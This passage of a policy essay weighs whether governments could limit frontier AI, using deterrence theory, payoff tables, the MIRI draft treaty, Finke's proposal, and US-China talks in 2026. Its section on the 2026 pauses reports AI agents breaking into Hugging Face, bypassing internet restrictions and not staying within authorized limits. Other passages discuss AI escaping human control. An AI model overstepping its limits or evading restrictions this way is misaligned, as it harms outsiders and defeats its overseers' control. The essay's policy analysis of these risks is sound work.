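That last limit depends on AI not undermining nuclear deterrence. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that it might. AI could help intelligence agencies locate missiles and submarines, and swarms of autonomous weapons could attack them or their command systems. A first strike would become less risky for the attacker, and every nuclear power would have to worry about losing its deterrent. If so, AI could be worth more to a state than any weapon since 1945. But each state would also have more to fear from a rival's AI, so mutual restraint would prevent more harm. Nobody has shown publicly that AI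 can find submarines reliably enough to make such an attack attractive.

Hatz argues that the nuclear comparison still has value despite differences like these, because it supplies theories of deterrence and examples of what not to do. That seems right. The missing plateau is a reason to expect that a limit on AI would need more inspection than nuclear agreements did, but it does not show that no limit could last.

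### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to matter as much as electricity or the internet, but they expect its benefits to come over decades rather than all at once. This is because laboratory results have to become products, people have to learn to use them, and organizations have to change around them. Factory owners gained little at first from replacing steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came about forty years later, after they had redesigned their buildings and production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will spread slowest where mistakes are dangerous, such as in hospitals, because people there will rightly insist on testing it.

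The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that the great powers that pulled ahead in past industrial revolutions were those that spread a general-purpose technology widely through their economies, and that these were not always the ones that invented it. If AI follows that pattern, a country gives up less by capping its best model than by failing to train engineers and adopt the models it already has.

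Surveys of businesses partly support this view. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, only 39 percent of respondents reported any effect of AI on their company's operating profit, and most of those put it below 5 percent. In early 2026 Ivan Yotzov, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues published a survey of almost 6,000 executives in four countries. More than 80 percent reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three.

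Evidence that workers' time savings turn into more final output is also weak. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of Danish workers to official records and found that chatbots saved users about 3 percent of their time but had no measurable effect on hours or earnings. Their data end in 2024, before the models that account for most of Anthropic's revenue came out. Surveys that look back three years have the same weakness.

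Amodei accepts that adoption takes time but thinks this only postpones the effects. He says that businesses are adopting AI faster than any earlier technology, and that startups will either help or replace established companies that are slow. Sales figures so far support his view. Mint reports that the number of customers worth at least $100,000 a year to Anthropic rose from around 1,500 in 2025 to more than 11,900 by September 2026. But what customers spend is evidence of what they hope to gain. If profits do not follow in a few years, many of them will presumably spend less.

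If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, states would give up less by limiting frontier AI, and on the low-value explanation a limit should be easier to keep. But fewer people would see a need for one, because the main argument for restraint is that very capable systems could cause a catastrophe, and people who expect slow, ordinary progress mostly do not expect that. People who think a limit is urgent tend to expect very powerful systems, and states would give up more by limiting those. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restricting who may develop AI, and prefer to make society better able to cope with accidents and misuse.

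Although danger and economic value are linked, a model could be dangerous well before it is worth much to the economy. A company may need years of reorganization to profit from a new model, while a criminal who wants to break into computer networks can start using it the day it comes out. Governments would give up the least by adopting a limit during that interval, if they recognized it.

### What governments believe

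States will decide whether to limit frontier AI based on what they expect from it, and those expectations may be wrong. Around 1970, the United States and the Soviet Union judged the value of biological weapons very differently. In December 2001, the United States gave notice that it would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, although its new interceptors had passed only a few tests. No one knew in either case what the weapons would be worth in a war.

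People can misjudge how much AI helps them even when they use it every day. In 2025 METR, an organization that tests AI systems, had experienced programmers do some tasks with AI tools and others without them. The programmers took 19 percent longer with the tools but believed afterward that the tools had made them about 20 percent faster. METR has since said that newer tools probably do save time. If programmers could be that wrong about work they had just done, a defense ministry could also be wrong about how much AI would help in a future war.

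Uncertainty about a weapon's usefulness has sometimes helped arms control. In a passage that AI Safety Fundamentals reprints, Paul Scharre suggests that states may accept an early ban because they do not want to start an arms race over something of doubtful value. He gives blinding lasers and weapons that modify the environment as examples. With frontier AI, uncertainty seems to make a limit harder to accept. Officials who consider a decisive advantage unlikely may still fund AI heavily, because the loss would be so great if a rival gained that advantage first. Disappointing profits would not remove that fear. A collapse in AI investment could convince finance ministries that a limit would give up little, while defense ministries still believed it would give up a lot.

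## Arguments that frontier AI could still be restrained, and the replies

A defense ministry that expects to give up a lot by limiting frontier AI is assuming that the new systems would do what their owners want. Some researchers think a sufficiently capable system might escape human control and kill everyone, in which case its builder would gain nothing. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022), who leads AI Impacts, compares such a system to a machine that spreads caviar on roads, which people could build but don't because it would be useless to its owner. She accepts that somebody might build ruinous AI by mistake, but sees no economic pressure to build it.

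This argument works even if disaster is uncertain. Suppose a country would gain 100 from building the system safely and 20 from the AI that an agreement permits, and would lose 1,000 in a catastrophe. If the chance of catastrophe is *p*, building is worth 100(1 − *p*) − 1,000*p* = 100 − 1,100*p*. Restraint is worth 20, provided that nobody else builds the system either, so it is better when *p* exceeds 80/1,100, or about 7 percent. Above that level the forgone value is negative, and under the low-value explanation a limit should be easy to keep.

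The threshold depends heavily on the inputs. Someone who expects AI to transform the economy might value building safely at 1,000, in which case restraint would be better only above 49 percent. If the loss from a catastrophe were 10,000 and the gain from building safely were still 100, the threshold would fall to 0.8 percent. The people who decide may also use different numbers from everyone else. Grace mentions people who hope AI will arrive in time to save their own generation from death, and scientists who might value a chance of success more than part of the future.

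### When a rival builds anyway

The 7 percent figure assumes that restraint removes the danger. If a rival builds the system anyway, the result depends on whether a second builder adds to the risk. The table gives the expected payoff to one country when a single builder creates a 10 percent chance of catastrophe.

| | Rival refrains | Rival builds, and a second builder adds no risk | Rival builds, and a second builder adds its own 10 percent risk |
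|---|---|---|---|
| Country refrains | 20 | −82 | −82 |
| Country builds | −10 | −10 | −109 |

If a second builder adds no risk, a country that refrains while its rival builds gives up the gain without removing the danger. Unless disaster were certain, it would do better to build, which is the trap Amodei describes. But if the rival refrains, the country does better to refrain too. Two governments that both believed in a 10 percent risk could therefore keep an agreement without any threat of punishment, as long as each could see that the other was complying. Such an agreement is easier to keep than one in the tariff model of Downs and colleagues, where each side gains by cheating on a partner who complies.

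If each builder adds an independent risk, restraint is even more attractive. With two builders, the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is 19 percent, and the country should refrain even though its rival is building. The 7 percent threshold then applies whether or not the rival builds. An agreement matters most at lower risks, between about 4 and 7 percent per builder. In that range, both countries would be better off if neither built, but each would gain by building regardless of what the other did, so they would need a way to enforce the agreement.

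Reality is probably somewhere between these two cases. Companies use similar methods, so their systems might fail for the same reasons, but competition from a second company may also lead the first to take less care.

The table also gives a country that refrains a payoff of 20 when its rival's system works as intended. That is too high if the rival could use the system to dominate it. If the payoff were −100 instead, the country would build in response to its rival unless each builder's independent risk exceeded about 18 percent. Fear of a rival can therefore lead a country to build even when it thinks the technology carries a substantial risk.

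An agreement between two countries may not be enough either. The draft treaty on superintelligence comes from a team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the team estimates that a Chinese company might catch up about six months into an American pause, and that if both countries paused, somebody else might catch up in a couple of years.

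People also disagree about the probability of catastrophe. The MIRI team cites a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of respondents at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task. Most respondents gave a figure below 10 percent, so experts could fall on either side of a 7 percent threshold. Amodei has put the chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent.

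Suppose one government puts the risk at 2 percent and another puts it at 15 percent. The first expects to give up 58 by refraining, while the second expects restraint to leave it 85 better off than a race. In principle the second could pay the first to refrain, as richer countries have paid for restraint before. But a government that hopes to be paid has a reason to claim that it sees little danger, and inspectors cannot check what it believes the way they can count chips.

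### What a limit could leave alone

Past agreements often exempted the uses people valued most, such as CFCs in asthma inhalers and civilian nuclear power. A limit on AI might do the same. The MIRI draft, published in November 2025, sets its limits by the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model:

- Above 10²⁴ operations, the draft bans training. This is about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model.
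- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer needs approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site and may use only techniques on an approved list.
- Below 10²², anyone may train a model without permission. Sixteen H100s, a common AI chip, would take about a week to reach this level.

People could keep using existing models, including the 50 to 100 that exceeded the cap in mid-2025, and could modify them with up to 10²³ further operations. The body running the agreement could also allow larger training runs for medicine, self-driving vehicles and safety tests.

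When it took effect, the draft would leave most of the present value of AI untouched, but it would forbid companies from training the new general-purpose models on which they are staking hundreds of billions of dollars. The team acknowledges that its plan would give up benefits, end the American lead and impose costs on industry and financial markets. The draft would also restrict research on better training methods, a restriction the team thinks would affect thousands or tens of thousands of people.

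Narrow AI could replace some of what a limit takes away. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, needed far less computing power than the draft's cap and has been very useful to biologists. A limit might encourage companies to build more such tools, as the Montreal Protocol encouraged research on substitutes for CFCs. This is another reason to doubt Dasdan's claim that AI has no substitute. But people want general-purpose models partly because they can do jobs that nobody has built a special tool for. The largest forecasts of growth depend on a machine that could do most human work, and a set of narrow systems would be a poor substitute for that. A better medical tool also would not help a government that wants AI mainly to stay ahead of a rival.

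### A cap that has to keep falling

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. The MIRI team cites an estimate that the number of operations needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. To hold capabilities constant at that rate, the parties would have to lower the cap from 10²⁴ operations to about 10²² within roughly four years. The draft also requires monitoring of any group of more than 16 H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025). After two years at that rate, fewer than two chips could do the same work as those 16, and eventually inspectors would have to monitor ordinary computers.

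Progress can also come suddenly. The transformer, the design behind current language models, saved about two years' worth of computing at once. The team therefore wants to restrict research as well as training, though it calls restricting research controversial and normally a bad idea.

Finke assumes a similar cap on computing but expects better data and algorithms to keep improving models under it. This makes the cap easier to accept, because the permitted models become better substitutes for those it rules out, but it also lets the danger grow. The two proposals differ most in how long they last and how a party can leave.

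| | MIRI draft | Finke |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Unlimited, possibly decades in practice | 5 years, then agreed terms for relaxing the cap, a 2-year extension, or an end |
| Notice before leaving | 12 months | 4 months |
| Conditions on a party that leaves | Must give up its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment | None specified |

Under Finke's plan, a new organization would use the five years to propose conditions for raising the cap. These would have to address AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. None of the treaties he reviews, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention, specifies an achievement that would make it unnecessary. His four months' notice for leaving is based on how long the fastest-built frontier data center took to construct. If a country outside the agreement started building one, the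 parties could leave in time to stay ahead.

Finke notes that companies under a fixed-term agreement could spend its last years preparing to resume and lobbying against renewal. Even if everybody complied, a five-year agreement would be much shorter than the few decades that the famous treaties have lasted.

The MIRI draft has the opposite problem, because a country would gain almost nothing by leaving it. A party that wanted to leave and build advanced AI would first have to surrender the equipment it needed. If it tried to build the AI anyway, the remaining parties could respond with sabotage or military strikes. Governments usually insist on better withdrawal terms. American negotiators refused to sign the Antarctic mining ban without a withdrawal clause, even though nobody was mining there.

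Countries could also give up more over time by staying in an agreement. Suppose permitted AI stays worth 20 while the gain from building safely grows from 100 to 200. A country would then prefer restraint only if it put the risk above 15 percent, rather than 7 percent. Safety research might lower the country's estimate of the risk, which would be a good reason to relax the limit. But governments could also lower their estimates because they wanted the gain.

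Compliance would be easiest to check at the largest sites. The MIRI team thinks that data centers with 100,000 AI chips are hard to hide, and that intelligence services can probably find those with 10,000. It is unsure about sites with 1,000 chips and expects groups of fewer than 100 chips to be quite hard to find. Chips that reliably report their own use may take another two to five years to develop, so inspectors would need physical access at first. That access would let them see companies' code and data, which raises the problem Coe and Vaynman describe, that inspections expose other secrets.

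The draft is also weak in the most important case, a suspected secret site, because inspecting one requires the consent of every member of the agreement's executive council. The United States and China would both sit on the council, so either could block an inspection of itself. The other would then have to rely on its own intelligence services.

### Technologies people have held back

Evidence about restraint also comes from outside treaties. Grace lists technologies that she thinks have substantial economic value but that people have slowed or avoided over safety or ethical concerns, including nuclear power, fracking, genetically modified food, human cloning and geoengineering. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Early recombinant DNA researchers, who combined genes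 from different organisms, organized a moratorium on their own work and then agreed on guidelines.

She adds that valuable technologies can stall even when nobody opposes them. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mold affected bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. She concludes that economic forces are weaker than people commonly think and leave room for real choices about technology.

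Maas points out that people overlook weapons nobody built, which makes restraint look rarer than it is. The same bias applies to other technologies, and he thinks it should make people slightly more optimistic about restraint. The selection effect, by contrast, makes treaties look stronger than they are.

These examples weaken the claim that people always build whatever is profitable. They are weaker evidence about frontier AI, because most of the restraint happened within countries and without military rivalry. When American regulators delayed a strep vaccine, for example, no foreign army gained an advantage. Restraint was also often incomplete. France banned fracking in 2011, while the United States used it to become the world's largest oil producer. American fracking did not defeat the purpose of the French ban, which was mainly to protect France's own land and water. But if one reckless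 AI developer could endanger everyone, bans in only some countries would not be enough.

The weapons on Grace's list involve military rivalry, but she is unsure whether they belong there, since they may not be useful. Genetic modification of humans is a closer parallel. Grace says it would make countries more competitive, yet hardly any pursue it, and they have held back without explicitly coordinating. China imprisoned a scientist who had edited the genes of babies. But as with cloning, the competitive pressure is weak because the children would take about twenty years to grow up, whereas a rival's new AI model could matter within months.

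### The pauses of 2026

AI companies did hold back in 2026, mostly after their own systems had misbehaved. In July, during a security evaluation, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September, another agent got around restrictions on internet access, and OpenAI announced a broader pause covering its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It also shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal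 safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

These decisions support Grace's point that a dangerous system may not be worth having. A company whose model attacks outsiders can lose customers and face lawsuits, so OpenAI had its own reasons to fix the problem first. The pauses do not show that a company would give up a model that worked well, or that it would stay paused for years while competitors moved ahead.

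Anthropic's experience fits the reply about rivals. The company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that it dropped that pledge in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy is sensible if others will build anyway and the danger stays the same, but it also means that the companies with the closest competitors are the least likely to stop.

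In January, Amodei called substantially slowing AI untenable. In September he published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which calls for independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation among governments. Anthropic committed unilaterally only to the evaluators. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised to match that commitment, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (2026). A company gives up much less by admitting evaluators than by slowing down. Still, two leading developers now say publicly that they would prefer a slower pace, which makes it harder to argue that companies want to race regardless of what their rivals do.

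### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Governments have been more cautious about slowing down. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, President Trump said the United States opposed "anything to control or stifle SI", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). SI, for "superintelligence", is his administration's term for AI. He also said the technology had some bad elements and needed careful management. Xi Jinping has called for more international cooperation, but has also urged countries to use open-source AI and offered to help developing countries build their capabilities. Neither leader proposed a cap, which would be harder to enforce if capable models spread more widely.

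The two governments have nevertheless started to talk. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that in September they agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. They had also agreed to set up a direct channel to warn each other about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

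According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) gives his fuller wording, which rules out autonomy only for "major military actions". It also reports that, according to China's state news agency, Xi had called for AI to remain under human control.

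Both governments probably give up little by accepting this rule. Commanders generally want to approve major attacks themselves, and the rule as Bessent described it would still let AI find and rank the targets. Nobody has announced any way to check compliance. In both respects, the rule resembles the 1963 promise to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit.

The harder questions remain open. Bessent also said the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China. George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, suggested that both sides might start with a relatively easy issue such as agricultural trade, because AI and chip controls are more contentious. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* quotes him as adding that early results can build trust. Starting with easier issues is an example of the selection effect, but it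 also suggests how an easy agreement might lead to a harder one.

A weak agreement has led to a stronger one before. As Finke points out, the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer committed governments to research but imposed no binding cuts. Governments agreed to binding cuts in Montreal two years later, after the ozone loss over Antarctica was discovered. The MIRI team sketches a similar path for AI, in which shared declarations and communication channels lead to advance notice of large training runs and only later to a cap. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December 2026. An agreement to give such notice would be more demanding than anything they have announced so far, because each country would have to tell its main rival what it was about to build.
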